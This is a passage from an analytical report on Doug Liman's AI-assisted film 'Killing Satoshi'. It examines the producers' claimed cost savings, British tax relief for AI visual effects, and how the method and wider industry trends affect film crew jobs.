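Besides the lighting department, he writes, the set is missing its builders, nearly all of the assistant directors' team and the "junior artists", as the Indian film industry calls extras. He says anyone who knows film-making can see that "entire departments just disappeared", and that the people in them had important skills. He reports the producers' answer, that cheaper films mean more films and therefore more work, but calls it a "spin". He also lists some of the new jobs, including AI producers, digital environment designers and hardware managers. The people who get them will have to understand both film-making and computing, which rules out many former lighting workers.

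He concludes that the strikers were right to be afraid and to demand protection, but that the protections they won could not hold the technology back forever. He compares them to a line in the sand that the tide has pushed further inland.

The actors' strike began on 14 July 2023 and ended 118 days later, on 9 November. He gives the same length but wrongly dates the agreement to 5 December, when the union announced that its members had ratified the contract. The writers had ended their own strike in late September.

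The mistake doesn't affect his argument, but the content of the agreement does. As Bordoloi describes them, the rules on replicas protect actors but don't stop a producer from generating a setting such as a beach. If Liman leaves the performances alone, as the producers promise, he can replace every set and lamp in the film without affecting the protections the actors won in 2023. The people whose work he replaces mostly belong to other unions, which were not on strike that year. So the film is weak evidence that the actors' protections failed, though it is better evidence that they were never going to help a lighting crew.

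Bordoloi also has hopes for the method. He writes that everyone got better at photography when digital cameras let photographers see a picture immediately. He thinks software that supplies much of the craft could do the same for people who make films with little or no money. In April he predicted that "in a few months" a good screenplay, some great actors and a large empty room would be enough to make a film that looks like one of Marvel's. He expected that designers, make-up artists and cinematographers would still have work, mostly before and after the shoot, and that most of the money would go to the AI side of the production.

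His stranger ideas include lighting an old film noir as brightly as an Indian television serial and remaking *Tokyo Story* with a moving camera, although its director, Yasujirō Ozu, was famous for keeping his still. The grey box also reminds him of *Dogville*, which Lars von Trier filmed with Nicole Kidman on a nearly empty stage with marks on the floor. He links that film to Dogme 95, the Danish movement against expensive and glossy cinema, and finds it ironic that AI might achieve what the movement wanted. *Dogville* was not a Dogme film, however. The movement did want film-making to be cheap, but its rules demanded real locations and forbade special lighting, so its founders would have objected to the grey box.

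His hopes and fears both come from the software's ability to do a lighting crew's work. It helps a beginner with an empty room who could never have hired a crew, but an established producer who could have hired one can use it instead. Whether film workers end up better or worse off depends on how many extra films people make and how many workers each of those films needs.

### Gadot: afraid, but not looking away

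In her podcast interview promoting another film, *The Runner*, Gadot said she was afraid of AI but would not "look away", so she was playing with it and trying to educate herself. "The train has left the station," she said, and actors would either work with AI or be "out of the game completely". In the meantime, she said, she would protect what she could by contract. Miller (2026) remarked in *Gal Gadot on Starring in AI Movie* that Gadot hardly sounds like a booster.

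If Gadot had refused the part, Liman would probably have cast somebody else, and her refusal would not have given any electrician a job. By accepting, she could bargain over how the software may be used on her, and terms that a star wins can become a model for actors with less power. This is a good argument for one actor accepting a part, but it is much weaker if many actors refuse together, which is how they won the 2023 rules.

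Tangermann (2026), in *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin*, called her comments tone deaf and reported plenty of mockery online. The A.V. Club wondered whom she meant by "you". It also said that her defence, that AI is only for the sets and the lighting, means its purpose is to replace the people who build sets and light them.

The most substantial reply came from Film Stories' *Gal Gadot defends starring in AI film*. It argues that Gadot, who reportedly has a fortune in the tens of millions, can afford to have lawyers study one contract for half a year, but most actors can't, and that a contract like hers does nothing for the crew. It assumes that wages were the production's largest saving, and that dozens or even hundreds of people who might have worked on the film were at home looking for jobs while her lawyers reviewed the contract. Gadot had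 said in the interview that the film had "a broad crew" and that a lot of people worked on it.

### The sceptics

Bordoloi and Gadot assume the method works. Other writers are less sure, or suspect that the film exists mainly to sell the method. No Film School asks whether *Killing Satoshi* is a "$70 million tech demo" meant to win Acme customers among studio executives who want to cut costs. Some of the best support for that suspicion comes from people friendly to the company. Kavanaugh told TheWrap that the early tests persuaded the producers they could launch a business as well as make a film. An unnamed visitor told IBTimes UK that many studio heads toured the London stage, a former car showroom, in a single week and left asking how soon they could start.

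Because the producers are looking for customers, they also have a strong reason to make the film look good.

Gizmodo's *Hollywood's First Big Budget AI-Generated Movie Is About Bitcoin, of Course* speculates that the producers want AI to be the star. It says they promote a technology they profit from, then keep stressing how many humans worked on the film because they know people dislike AI in art. To handle the 200 locations more cheaply, it suggests filming somewhere else and pretending. John Carpenter's crew shot much of *Escape from New York* in St. Louis, and audiences didn't mind.

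In February, InsideHook's *Why Is a High-Profile Bitcoin Biopic Planning to Use Generative AI?* had already questioned the purpose of using the technology. Film-makers were changing performances after the shoot long before AI, and *Sky Captain and the World of Tomorrow* put its actors in computer-generated settings more than twenty years ago. The producers would presumably answer that AI is cheaper, since those older settings took artists far more labour to build.

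The complaint in The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* is partly about the producers' wording. The writer acknowledges that the software isn't supposed to touch anything human, but asks why the producers would then advertise the film as "fully generated". He guesses that they don't think they could get away with AI actors yet, and that the phrase is a "normalization effort" to get audiences used to the idea. He sees the same effort in Grey's story about colleagues who privately accept that AI is inevitable. Nobody can check a story like that, and it makes public objections sound insincere.

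He also expects the pictures to be dull. He writes that Disney pays artists to design the scenery on its LED walls, whereas Liman's AI artists will produce something "far more generic". Scholl's team did design the places, using drawings and models, which partly answers this criticism. But only the finished shots can show how much of their design remains after the software is used.

Kotaku thinks the project misjudges the public, which doesn't like AI and doesn't want to pay ticket prices to see it. It argues that the money comes instead from investors, whom companies attract by advertising their use of AI, whether or not the technology ever pays off. Its example is Netflix's $600 million purchase of Ben Affleck's company InterPositive. InsideHook pointed out that *Late Night with the Devil* and *The Brutalist* met with a backlash over much smaller uses of AI, but conceded that people still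 went to see them. In May the blog World of Reel asked which American studio would want the film, and could suggest only the small distributors Vertical, Ketchup and Briarcliff.

### What the unions have said

The actors' unions Equity and SAG-AFTRA appear to have made no public statement about *Killing Satoshi*. Neither do the film crews' unions, Bectu in Britain and IATSE in North America. The closest thing to a statement is Gadot's uncorroborated claim that SAG-AFTRA called her lawyers for advice on updating its own contract.

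Their silence doesn't necessarily mean approval. Equity's general secretary, Paul W. Fleming, speaking about the technology in general, told Sienna Rodgers of PoliticsHome that it "cannot and should not be stopped" and "should be regulated". His starting point is close to Gadot's, but he wants rules that cover everyone, including actors who can't pay for six months of legal work.

Some crew members' representatives are angrier. The Art Directors Guild, an IATSE local whose members include production designers, attacked Martin Scorsese for using generative AI to prepare films and for backing an AI start-up. In The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, the journalist, not the guild, added that Liman and Darren Aronofsky were going a step further than Scorsese.

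### Where they disagree

Kavanaugh, Bordoloi, Gadot and Fleming all think that AI is in film-making to stay. They and the sceptics part company over five questions:

- Did AI really make this film so much cheaper? Kavanaugh compares it with a shoot in 200 real places, and Gizmodo compares it with a shoot that fakes them.
- What happens to jobs? The producers expect more films to mean more work, but a lighting technician gains nothing if the extra films don't need one.
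- Will the software leave the performances alone? In February the producers reserved the right to alter them, and in April they said they would not.
- Will distributors buy the film, and will audiences accept it? Kotaku expects the public to stay away. The producers are counting on people to care about the story and the stars.
- Will other productions adopt the method? Grey and Bordoloi both think so. If they are wrong, *Killing Satoshi* will be an expensive curiosity, and it won't have killed Hollywood.

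## Whether AI cut the cost from $300 million to $70 million

The claim comes from the producers. During the shoot in March, Kavanaugh told TheWrap that they had "budgeted out" a conventional version at over $300 million and realised that AI could bring the cost down. TheWrap's report from the set put the AI version's budget at $70 million. Nobody has published an itemised budget for either version, and Kavanaugh declined to break down the $70 million when TheWrap followed up. No Film School wrote that outsiders probably can't check the conventional estimate without the script or the help of a line producer, the person who works out what a script will cost to film.

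The $70 million is also a budget, not the final cost. TheWrap published the figure in April, when the AI artists still had most of their 30 weeks of work left.

### A saving on a film nobody would have made

Cutting the cost from $300 million to $70 million saves $230 million, or 77%. Across 200 locations, the conventional version averages $1.5 million per location and the AI version $350,000. These averages are a bit misleading because they divide the whole budget, including Affleck's fee and the music, by the number of locations.

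The film's running time isn't public, but at 110 minutes it would average 33 seconds per location. Some scenes must last several minutes, so many of the places probably appear for only a few seconds. For a few seconds in Antarctica, a conventional producer would buy existing footage of the ice or ask Schenk to set the scene somewhere closer, rather than fly the cast there. One room with different curtains can serve as a hotel room in both Las Vegas and Antigua. The grey box let Liman film ten locations a day, which no travelling crew could do, but he needed that speed only because nobody had shortened the list of locations.

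Kavanaugh called the 200-location version "obviously unproducible". He meant this as an argument for AI, but it weakens the claim about savings, because AI didn't save anyone $230 million if no studio would have spent the $300 million.

Kavanaugh later attributed much of the $300 million estimate for a conventional shoot to extra time, travel and logistics. TheWrap pointed out that *Jurassic World: Rebirth*, which needed dinosaur effects, cost $180 million. No Film School associates budgets of $300 million with superhero films and *Avatar* sequels. Kavanaugh could reply that those films don't visit 200 places, though film-makers normally limit the number of locations because they are expensive.

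### Acme's figures don't fit together easily

IBTimes UK cites unnamed people familiar with Acme who say the company can make a film for about 20% of the usual "below-the-line" cost. That cost covers nearly everything except the fees of the writer, producers, director and main actors.

This makes it possible to test the producers' claim. Call the above-the-line cost A and assume it is the same in both versions. Call the conventional below-the-line cost B. In millions of dollars,

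A + B = 300

A + 0.2B = 70.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.8B = 230, so B is 287.5 and A is 12.5. That leaves $12.5 million for Liman, Schenk, the producers and four well-known actors, which is possible if they accepted low fees in return for a share of the profits. But TheWrap presumes that a significant part of the $70 million went to the stars and the director. If the above-the-line cost was $25 million, the rest of the AI version cost $45 million. Five times that is $225 million, so the conventional film would have cost $250 million in total.

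The test is inconclusive because "about 20%" is imprecise. At 15%, the same calculation leaves $29 million for the people above the line, which is easier to believe.

IBTimes UK also says that location scouting, set construction, travel, permits and other logistics often take up 20% to 30% of a film's budget. Cutting 30% from $300 million leaves $210 million, which is still $140 million more than the film's $70 million budget. A film with 200 real locations would spend a much larger share on logistics than usual, but the producers still have to explain that $140 million difference. Acme's planning software, which reportedly saves $15 million or more on a big production, would account for about a tenth of it.

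Acme says it can cut shooting schedules by 60% to 70%, according to JustLuxe, whose profile of the company is as flattering as the one in IBTimes UK. If the 20-day shoot reflects such a cut, a conventional shoot would have taken 50 to 67 days. Even in 67 days, a crew would have to film at three locations a day, some of them on different continents. So Acme seems to base its general claim on a comparison with a normal film, while the $300 million is the price of a very unusual one.

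### Cheaper ways to tell the story

A fairer comparison is with how a sensible producer would film the same story without generative AI. They could use fewer locations, film the actors in front of a green screen and build the settings digitally, or use an LED wall. The budgets below are commonly reported figures. They are rough, because studios rarely publish their accounts, but good enough to test a gap of $230 million. The last column adjusts them approximately for US inflation.

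| Production | How the film-makers handled the settings | Reported budget | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Network* (2010) | Ordinary locations and built sets | $40 million | $60 million |
| *The Bourne Identity* (2002) | Locations in several European countries | $60 million | $110 million |
| *Sky Captain and the World of Tomorrow* (2004) | Blue screen and digital sets | $70 million | $120 million |
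| *The Creator* (2023) | Small crew at real locations, with digital additions | $80 million | $90 million |
| *The Mandalorian*, first season (2019) | LED wall for about half of it | $15 million per episode | $20 million per episode |

The first two are the best guides to a version with fewer locations. Kavanaugh has compared *Killing Satoshi* to *The Social Network*, which tells the story of a technology and a legal fight mostly in ordinary rooms. Liman directed *The Bourne Identity*, a thriller that feels wide-ranging although it visits far fewer than 200 places. Adjusted for inflation, *The Social Network* cost slightly less than *Killing Satoshi*, and *The Bourne Identity* cost $40 million more.

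*Sky Captain* is the closest match in method. Its actors worked on blue-screen stages near London, and artists built almost all of its world on computers. Its budget was also $70 million, but in 2004 dollars, so Liman's film is about 40% cheaper after inflation. That difference probably overstates AI's contribution, because conventional effects software and computers have also become much better and cheaper since 2004. On the other hand, *Killing Satoshi* has to show a realistic Las Vegas, which is a stricter standard than *Sky Captain*'s hazy 1930s fantasy had to meet.

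At about 40 minutes an episode, 110 minutes of *The Mandalorian* would cost roughly $55 million in today's money. That figure makes the LED wall look cheaper than it would be for a film, because a series can spread the cost of its costumes, models and digital scenery over many episodes. The wall suits long scenes in a few places, but this script has 200 settings, and artists would have to finish them all before the actors arrived.

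The consultancy Bain gives one example of savings from virtual production, which uses computer-made scenery in planning and filming. A studio bought a science-fiction script that another studio had expected to lose money on. The new studio replanned the film around virtual production and cut the budget by more than 40%. Bain doesn't name the film, so the figure is hard to check. A 40% cut to the $300 million conventional estimate for "Killing Satoshi" would still leave a budget of $180 million.

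*The Creator* shows that filming on location can cost less than $1.5 million per place. Its director, Gareth Edwards, took a small crew around Asia and had artists add robots and futuristic buildings to the footage afterwards.

These productions are imperfect comparisons, but they suggest that a well-cast, globe-trotting thriller made without generative AI would cost between $60 million and $120 million. By that estimate, Liman and Acme saved between nothing and about 40%. They may also have got a bigger-looking film for the money, but nobody outside the production can judge that yet.

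### What costs as much as before

AI doesn't lower Gal Gadot's fee or the price of a script by an established writer. The production also had conventional wardrobe and props departments, and Affleck's prosthetic make-up took the same work as it would on any other film.

The comparison excludes marketing, which a distributor usually pays for on top of the production budget. Marketing a wide release can cost tens of millions of dollars, and shooting in a former car showroom doesn't reduce that cost.

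The 20-day shoot probably saved less on wages than its length suggests. Kavanaugh told TheWrap that the cast and crew were paid "full freight", meaning what they would have earned on a shoot of standard length. The short schedule did save on stage time, equipment and hotels, and the production also saved on wages by hiring fewer people.

The method also added costs. Lawyers spent six months on Gadot's contract, and Acme had to test the software, convert the showroom and develop the technology it is now patenting. Nobody has said whether the money for that development came from the film's budget or from Acme separately. If Acme paid separately, the $70 million leaves out part of the film's cost. Otherwise, the next film could be cheaper.

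### The price of 158,400 frames

The biggest new expense is the work of turning grey walls into finished pictures. For a 110-minute film at 24 frames a second, the artists need

110 × 60 × 24 = 158,400 frames.

The production planned for 55 AI artists and 30 weeks of post-production. If they all work five days a week for the whole period, they have

55 × 5 × 30 = 8,250 working days.

Each artist therefore has to finish an average of about 19 frames a day, or 0.8 seconds of film, though some will spend weeks on a difficult shot while others finish an easy one in an afternoon. That is slow for software that can generate a clip in minutes, so the producers evidently expected the artists to make many corrections.

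Acme hasn't disclosed what it pays. If each artist cost $1,000 a day, including overheads, the team would cost $8.25 million, about 12% of the budget. An extra week would add $275,000, so even a delay of several months wouldn't change the total much.

The speed of the software matters far more. Liman's first estimate for post-production was 40 years, according to PPC Land, though he may have been imagining a much smaller team. Over 40 years, 55 artists would work 572,000 days and, at $1,000 a day, cost $572 million, which is more than filming on location would have cost. If he meant the estimate seriously, the method became affordable only because the tools or the team's way of using them improved enormously during the project.

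#### *Catacombs* and *Hell Grind*

Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours on his short film *Catacombs* and counted 3,229 attempts at generating still images and video clips. He told Dean that he finished the film within a month, and that a single clip from Seedance 2, the video generator he used, sometimes took 8 to 18 minutes. He edited and planned the next shots while he waited.

Generating clips becomes expensive when one mistake spoils an otherwise good clip, because each new attempt means another wait and usually another charge. Mendiboure said, for example, that AI often broke the 180-degree rule, which keeps the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two characters so that they still face each other when the film cuts between them. Liman avoids this particular problem because a real camera already fixed the angle of each shot.

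*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy, is better evidence about cost than *Catacombs*, which gives a measure of time. The AI video company Higgsfield showed the film at a side event during Cannes in May. According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, 15 people in Kazakhstan made it for about $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. They reportedly took 14 days.

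For the first 25 minutes of the film, the team generated 16,181 clips to get 253 shots, or about 64 clips per shot. Each prompt produced about 15 seconds of video, so the team made roughly 67 hours of footage. Many prompts were around 3,000 words long, with instructions as basic as not letting props float.

Even with all that waste, the computing cost about $4,200 per finished minute. At that rate, 110 minutes would cost $463,000, less than 1% of Liman's budget. Images for a cinema screen, matched to real actors, would need more computing, but even ten times as much would cost $4.6 million. So computing costs probably won't determine whether Acme's method is cheap. The number of people needed to check and correct the results matters more.

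Higgsfield's accounts are harder to interpret because it owns the platform. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the budget reflects what the clips cost, or would cost, to generate there. Higgsfield also estimates that a comparable film would normally cost $50 million, which implies a saving of 99%. This comparison has the same problem as Kavanaugh's, because a company selling an AI method estimated the price of a conventional film that nobody was going to make.

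### Savings on other productions

The lowest reported cost is $2,000, for *Dreams of Violets*, an AI-generated feature that Prof G Media saw at the 2026 Tribeca festival. A reader commented on Prof G Media's article that this covers only subscriptions and computing, not the cost of developing the software or pay for the artists whose work was used to train it. Such low figures don't help much in judging a production that pays 261 cast and crew members.

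In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that generative AI had helped make a shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than conventional effects would have, and that the series couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise. Netflix is also describing its own work, but this example is more relevant because the shot is finished and appears in a released series. The speedup applies to only one shot, though, so it doesn't imply a tenfold cut in the cost of the series.

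The percentage saved on a whole film is the share of the budget that AI affects multiplied by the percentage by which AI cuts that share's cost. Studio executives told McKinsey that they expected efficiency gains of as much as 80% to 90% in visual effects and 3D modeling. If that work takes a quarter of a film's budget and its cost falls by 80% to 90%, the whole film becomes 20% to 23% cheaper. A Morgan Stanley analysis from July 2025 put the possible reduction for film and television at up to 30%, according to EM360Tech. Both sets of figures are forecasts rather than measurements of what producers have saved.

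If AI cuts the cost of the work it affects by 80% to 90%, it would have to affect 85% to 96% of the conventional budget to save 77% overall. That is plausible only if travel and sets make up most of the budget, as they would in Kavanaugh's 200-location version. Most films don't spend their budgets that way, so other producers probably wouldn't save as much, even if his figures are right.

One executive told McKinsey that when effects got cheaper in the past, studios spent the savings on making films look better, so the films didn't get cheaper. *Killing Satoshi* seems to fit this pattern, because the producers used AI to keep 200 locations in the script when they could have cut most of them and made a smaller film.

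### How British tax relief treats the AI work

Because Liman filmed in London, the production may be able to get some of its money back from the British government. Producers can claim the Audio-Visual Expenditure Credit on money they spend in the UK. The credit is worth 34% of ordinary film costs, but producers can claim on no more than 80% of their total core costs. For visual effects the rate is 39% and the cap doesn't apply, according to HMRC, the tax authority. The credit is itself taxed at 25%. For a film made entirely in Britain, the relief after tax is therefore

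ordinary costs: 0.80 × 0.34 × 0.75 = 20.4%

visual effects: 0.39 × 0.75 = 29.25%.

KPMG gives the same two results. A producer ends up paying £79.60 for £100 spent on building a set and £70.75 for £100 spent on visual effects. The higher rate applies to effects costs from January 2025, so it was in place well before Scholl began designing the sets.

The government originally planned to exclude generative AI from the higher rate but changed its mind after hearing from the industry, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Enhanced VFX Audio Visual Expenditure Credit October 2024* (2024). HMRC's detailed rules, in *Expenditure credit calculation*, list AI tools among the technology that qualifies. The person doing the work has to be in the UK, but the computers can be abroad. Cloud computing and software licences of less than two years count, while hardware generally doesn't.

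These rules suit Acme's method better than the alternatives. A producer can claim the higher rate for generating a backdrop or for making the images shown on an LED wall. Hiring the wall, running it during the shoot, building a real set, paying the director and filming the actors can earn only the ordinary credit.

The production must also spend at least 10% of its core budget in the UK and either pass a cultural test or be an official co-production, according to UK Screen Alliance's *Applying UK Incentives to Post & VFX*. To get the extra effects relief, it needs a final certificate from the British Film Institute as well, according to the government's policy paper *Additional tax relief for visual effects (VFX)* (2024).

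Nobody has reported whether *Killing Satoshi* has applied for the relief. Acme has offices in London and Los Angeles but hasn't said where the 55 artists work. If $10 million went to AI work in Britain, the relief would be about $2.9 million, compared with $2 million at the ordinary rate. The extra $900,000 is about 0.4% of the supposed $230 million saving.

The ordinary credit could matter more. If the whole $70 million were eligible British spending, relief at 20.4% would be $14.3 million. Kavanaugh hasn't said whether his figure or the conventional estimate accounts for tax relief.

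HMRC distinguishes visual effects from animation, and it normally expects effects to be added to live-action footage or to fill gaps in it, not to make up most of a film's images. Generated backdrops behind filmed actors fit that description well, but a "fully-generated" film doesn't, so the producers might want to leave that slogan out of a tax claim.

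## What the method does to film crews' jobs

The producers told TheWrap that *Killing Satoshi* employed 107 cast members, 100 crew on the shoot and 54 other crew, and that 55 AI artists would work on it in post-production. If these groups don't overlap, the total is 316 people, 209 of them behind the camera. But the producers may have counted some of the AI artists among the 54 other crew, since PPC Land reports that AI artists were already working in the editing room during the shoot, alongside the production designer. If all 54 were AI artists, the crew would number only about 155. The true number is probably closer to 209, because a film also needs designers, editors and accountants who rarely appear on set.

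Headcounts also leave out how long people worked. Excluding preparation, the shoot crew worked about 100 × 20 = 2,000 days, while the AI artists would work 8,250 if all of them stayed for the full 30 weeks. Most of the labour has moved from the set to computers. Kavanaugh says the short schedule did not reduce the shoot crew's pay, but a producer who adopts the method to save money has little reason to keep paying people for weeks they don't work.

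### Which departments kept their work

Wardrobe and make-up changed least, because the camera filmed real clothes and faces. The film also had a traditional props department, although the set held only a few props. Scholl's designers may have had more to do than usual, because they had about 200 places to draw. TheWrap noted in its follow-up article that Braham kept his job as cinematographer but had a smaller camera team.

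The trades that build sets or take people to locations lost the most work. Carpenters made plain stairs and platforms instead of hotel and casino sets, and set painters presumably had almost nothing to paint. The production needed fewer drivers and, because it used a single stage, very few location staff. TheWrap concluded that if many films used the method, it would mainly harm blue-collar workers.

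TheWrap wrote from the set that lighting jobs "weren't relevant to the process". A week later Kavanaugh said the crew had included gaffers, who lead the electricians lighting a scene, and grips, who rig the supports for cameras and lamps. These accounts can both be true, because somebody had to hang and power the overhead lamps but nobody had to move them between shots. Kavanaugh has also said that a human lighting technician directs the software, which preserves one person's judgement about light but not the jobs of the people who would have carried the cables.

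Bordoloi says that almost the entire team of assistant directors also disappeared, but he gives no source, and neither of TheWrap's articles mentions them. Assistant directors plan each day's filming, get the actors to the set on time and manage the extras. A shoot with 107 cast members and perhaps ten locations a day would have been hard to run without a few of them. If Liman filmed no crowds, he could have done without the junior assistant directors who manage extras, so Bordoloi is probably exaggerating a real reduction in the team.

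In the United States, assistant directors belong to the Directors Guild of America (DGA), whose June 2026 agreement renewed a 2023 rule that, according to the DGA, members' work "must continue to be performed by a person". The rule prevents a studio from giving an assistant director's work to software, but it doesn't protect work that disappears because a film has no extras to manage.

Actors may have gained jobs. PPC Land reports that Liman said he used 125 to 140 actors, while his line producer wanted 70 and pointed out that *The Bourne Identity* had needed only 50. Liman wanted more characters because the story visits more places. The producers counted 107 actors, but Liman may have included people who came in for reshoots. But Bordoloi lists extras among the missing workers, and nobody has said who will fill the streets of Las Vegas in the finished film.

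Most of the new jobs are for AI artists. Julina Tatlock of 30 Ninjas worked on the set as AI supervisor, and the company hired out-of-work film editors, as well as screenwriters who now generate shots. These jobs employ people with film experience, but an unemployed electrician can't easily take one.

Losing junior jobs could leave film crews short of experts later, because juniors learn by working next to experienced people. If a production needs one lighting expert and no electricians, it gets by for now, but nobody is learning to become the next expert. A video editor interviewed for Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of AI and creative work in California, no longer had a budget for an assistant but had "heard all about these great tools". Queen Mary University of London's *BECTU map*, which sets out how AI might affect the crafts that the British crew union Bectu represents,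 lists lower demand for assistants as a possible effect, though no one has measured whether this is happening.

### Ten thousand jobs, five hundred or none

Whether 209 is a small crew depends on how many people would have worked on the film without AI. Bordoloi writes that a conventional version would have employed up to 10,000 people, mostly in visual effects, with about 2,000 of them in the "actual production". He doesn't give a source for these numbers, but they come right after a sentence about the producers inviting journalists to see the process, so the producers may have supplied them.

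A crew of 10,000 seems too large. The credits of the biggest effects films usually list a few thousand people, and TheWrap says only that major blockbusters can employ "thousands". Credits leave out some effects workers, but with a crew of 10,000 they would have to leave out more than half the people who worked on the film. A crew of 2,000 is more plausible, since a production that really travelled to 200 places would hire local crews in many countries.

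The table shows how many films like *Killing Satoshi* it would take to employ as many people as one conventionally made film. The comparison is based on an assumed crew of 500, including effects artists, for an ordinary $70 million thriller.

| What producers would otherwise have made | People on that film | People on *Killing Satoshi* | AI films needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $300 million version, with all cast and crew | 10,000 | 316 | 32 |
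| The $300 million version, without most effects artists | 2,000 | 209 | 10 |
| An ordinary $70 million thriller | 500 | 209 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 209 | 0 |

The second row favors the producers because its crew of 209 includes AI artists doing what used to be effects work. Without them, the crew is 154 and the calculation gives 13 films.

The first two rows, like the producers' claim about savings, rely on a comparison with a version of the film that nobody was going to pay for. TheWrap's description of the crew as "fairly on par for an independent feature" doesn't help much either, because most independent features cost far less than $70 million. The third row is the best guide to what would happen if producers started using the method on films they would have made anyway. More than half of the jobs on each film would be lost.

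Kavanaugh makes the comparison in the last row, and he may be right about this film. It depends on what the investors would otherwise have done with their $70 million. An ordinary film investor might have backed another thriller, with real sets and a larger crew. But if Ayre is paying for a significant part of this film, as Puck reported, that money might not have gone to any other film, because he has a special interest in Craig Wright.

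### Would cheaper films mean more work?

Kavanaugh told TheWrap that his critics are too afraid of AI to consider that it could lead to more films. Cheaper production usually leads to more films, but crews would need enough additional ones to make up for any work lost on each film.

Suppose the method replaced ten blockbusters a year, each costing $300 million and employing 2,000 people. To keep those 20,000 jobs, producers would have to make

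20,000 ÷ 209 ≈ 96 films

like *Killing Satoshi*. At $70 million each they would cost $6.7 billion, more than twice the $3 billion that the ten blockbusters cost. If the industry spent the same $3 billion as before, it could afford about 43 of the cheaper films, with roughly 9,000 crew jobs. So even if producers put every dollar they saved into more films, more than half of the jobs would disappear. The reason is that the AI film employs three crew members per million dollars, and the blockbuster nearly seven.

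These figures depend on Bordoloi's unsourced claim of 2,000 people per blockbuster. With 1,000 people per blockbuster, 48 films would be enough and would cost $3.4 billion, only slightly more than before. The producers' argument could work if conventional crews are much smaller than Bordoloi thinks, but then their method would also replace fewer people.

Finding the money for dozens of extra films would be hard now. Production starts in the United States fell from 251 in 2021 to 159, according to KFGO. Liman says Hollywood makes only a quarter as many big-budget films as it used to. Pact (2026), the British producers' association, wrote in June that independent films in Britain have become harder to finance and that producers are making fewer of them.

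Audience demand also limits how many extra films the industry can support. Cinemas and other film exhibitors in the United States cut 25,000 jobs, or 17%, in ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which suggests that they aren't short of films to show. A cheaper film can make a profit with a smaller audience, so some of the extra films would still be profitable. But AI doesn't obviously reduce the cost of advertising a film or the time it takes to watch one.

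Acme has ten more projects in its pipeline. If each had a crew of 209, together they would employ about as many people as Bordoloi's single conventional blockbuster. Those jobs would be welcome, particularly if nobody else would have made the films, but they would be few compared with the number of people looking for work.

The number of crew members per film may also keep falling. Liman said in May that, over about two months, improvements in the software had cut the estimate for his post-production from three years to six months. Artists have work on this film largely because the software makes mistakes. Otis College's interviewers heard about a television production where paying 15 artists to fix AI output cancelled out the savings. As the software improves, productions like that will save money and no longer need some of those artists. The entire team for *Hell Grind*, the AI feature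 made in Kazakhstan, was 15 people.

### Why film jobs were already disappearing

Film crews were in trouble well before Liman began filming in the grey box. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs in American film and video production every month. The Washington Times (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gives figures for Los Angeles County and FilmLA's count of shoot days (days of filming in the area). KFGO reports television and film separately.

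| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production jobs | 289,000 (October 2022) | 185,200 (February 2026) | −36% |
| Film and sound recording jobs, Los Angeles County | 142,000 (2022) | 100,000 (late 2024) | −30% |
| All shoot days, Los Angeles | 36,792 (2022) | 19,694 (2025) | −46% |
| Television shoot days, Los Angeles | 18,560 (2021) | 6,582 (2025) | −65% |
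| Film shoot days, Los Angeles | 3,406 (2021) | 1,999 (2025) | −41% |

October 2022 was the peak of a boom, so the first row makes the long-term decline look worse than it is. Over ten years, the same industry lost 21% of its jobs. The monthly count also fluctuates. It was 200,200 in January 2026, 15,000 higher than the preliminary figure for February.

Payroll counts can miss people who still have work but get less of it. Crew members worked 36% fewer hours than in 2022, according to The Washington Times, a bigger drop than the 30% fall in Los Angeles jobs.

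AI-generated sets can't have caused most of the film job losses in Los Angeles County, because the losses came too early. The county had already lost 42,000 film jobs by the end of 2024. When Liman and Kavanaugh committed to their project, around the beginning of that year, Liman thought it would take 40 years to finish.

The main cause was that "Hollywood is making less stuff," according to a To Vima article on the Los Angeles entertainment industry. Streaming companies had competed to make as many series as possible, but subscriptions didn't cover the costs, so they began cutting back in 2022. The strikes of 2023 then stopped much of the remaining production. To Vima adds that the film business has never recovered from the closing of cinemas in the pandemic.

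Productions also moved away. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* reports that the number of released television projects shot in Los Angeles fell from 105 in 2023 to 77 in 2024, while the British number rose from 22 to 39. This shows that the decline was partly local, though not that the same shows moved to Britain. Variety says foreign tax incentives and skilled crews abroad have been drawing work away for 20 or 30 years. It puts the national loss since 2022 at 73,000 production jobs, two-thirds of them in Los Angeles. That is much smaller than the fall from the peak to February in the government's series, probably because Variety used different months. California has responded by raising the limit on its film tax credits from $330 million to $750 million.

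Liman shot *Killing Satoshi*, an American film, in London, so an electrician in Los Angeles wouldn't have worked on it even if the sets had been real.

Mergers are mostly a future threat. The damage since 2022 came before the planned merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, but studios may order fewer films after they merge. Damon Lindelof, the co-creator of *Lost*, was referring to that merger when he warned on Instagram about "thousands and thousands of Grips and Gaffers". TheWrap quoted him in its article about Liman's film, so readers could easily think he meant AI.

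#### The Otis College study

The most thorough attempt to separate AI from the other causes is *Creative Disruption*, which Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, published in April 2026. Two economists used unemployment insurance records to count jobs and found that California had lost 114,000 creative jobs, about 14%, since late 2022. Film, television and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs.

They divided the change into three parts with a method called shift-share analysis:

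change in jobs = national effect + industry effect + regional effect.

If California had 100 film jobs and national employment grew by 4%, the national effect would be +4 jobs. If film jobs across the country fell by 10%, the industry would be doing 14 points worse than the economy, so the industry effect would be −14. If California actually lost 30 film jobs, the remaining −20 would be the regional effect. In the real data, trends in the creative industries accounted for half of the 114,000 lost jobs, and conditions particular to California accounted for the other half.

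The economists then checked whether jobs had disappeared where AI was most able to do the work. Using three published measures of each occupation's exposure to AI, they found that the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than employment in the rest of California's economy. Writers and artists had gained jobs, while actors and dancers, who are less exposed, had lost them. They conclude that AI "is not responsible" for the decline, which they attribute to high costs in California and changes within each industry.

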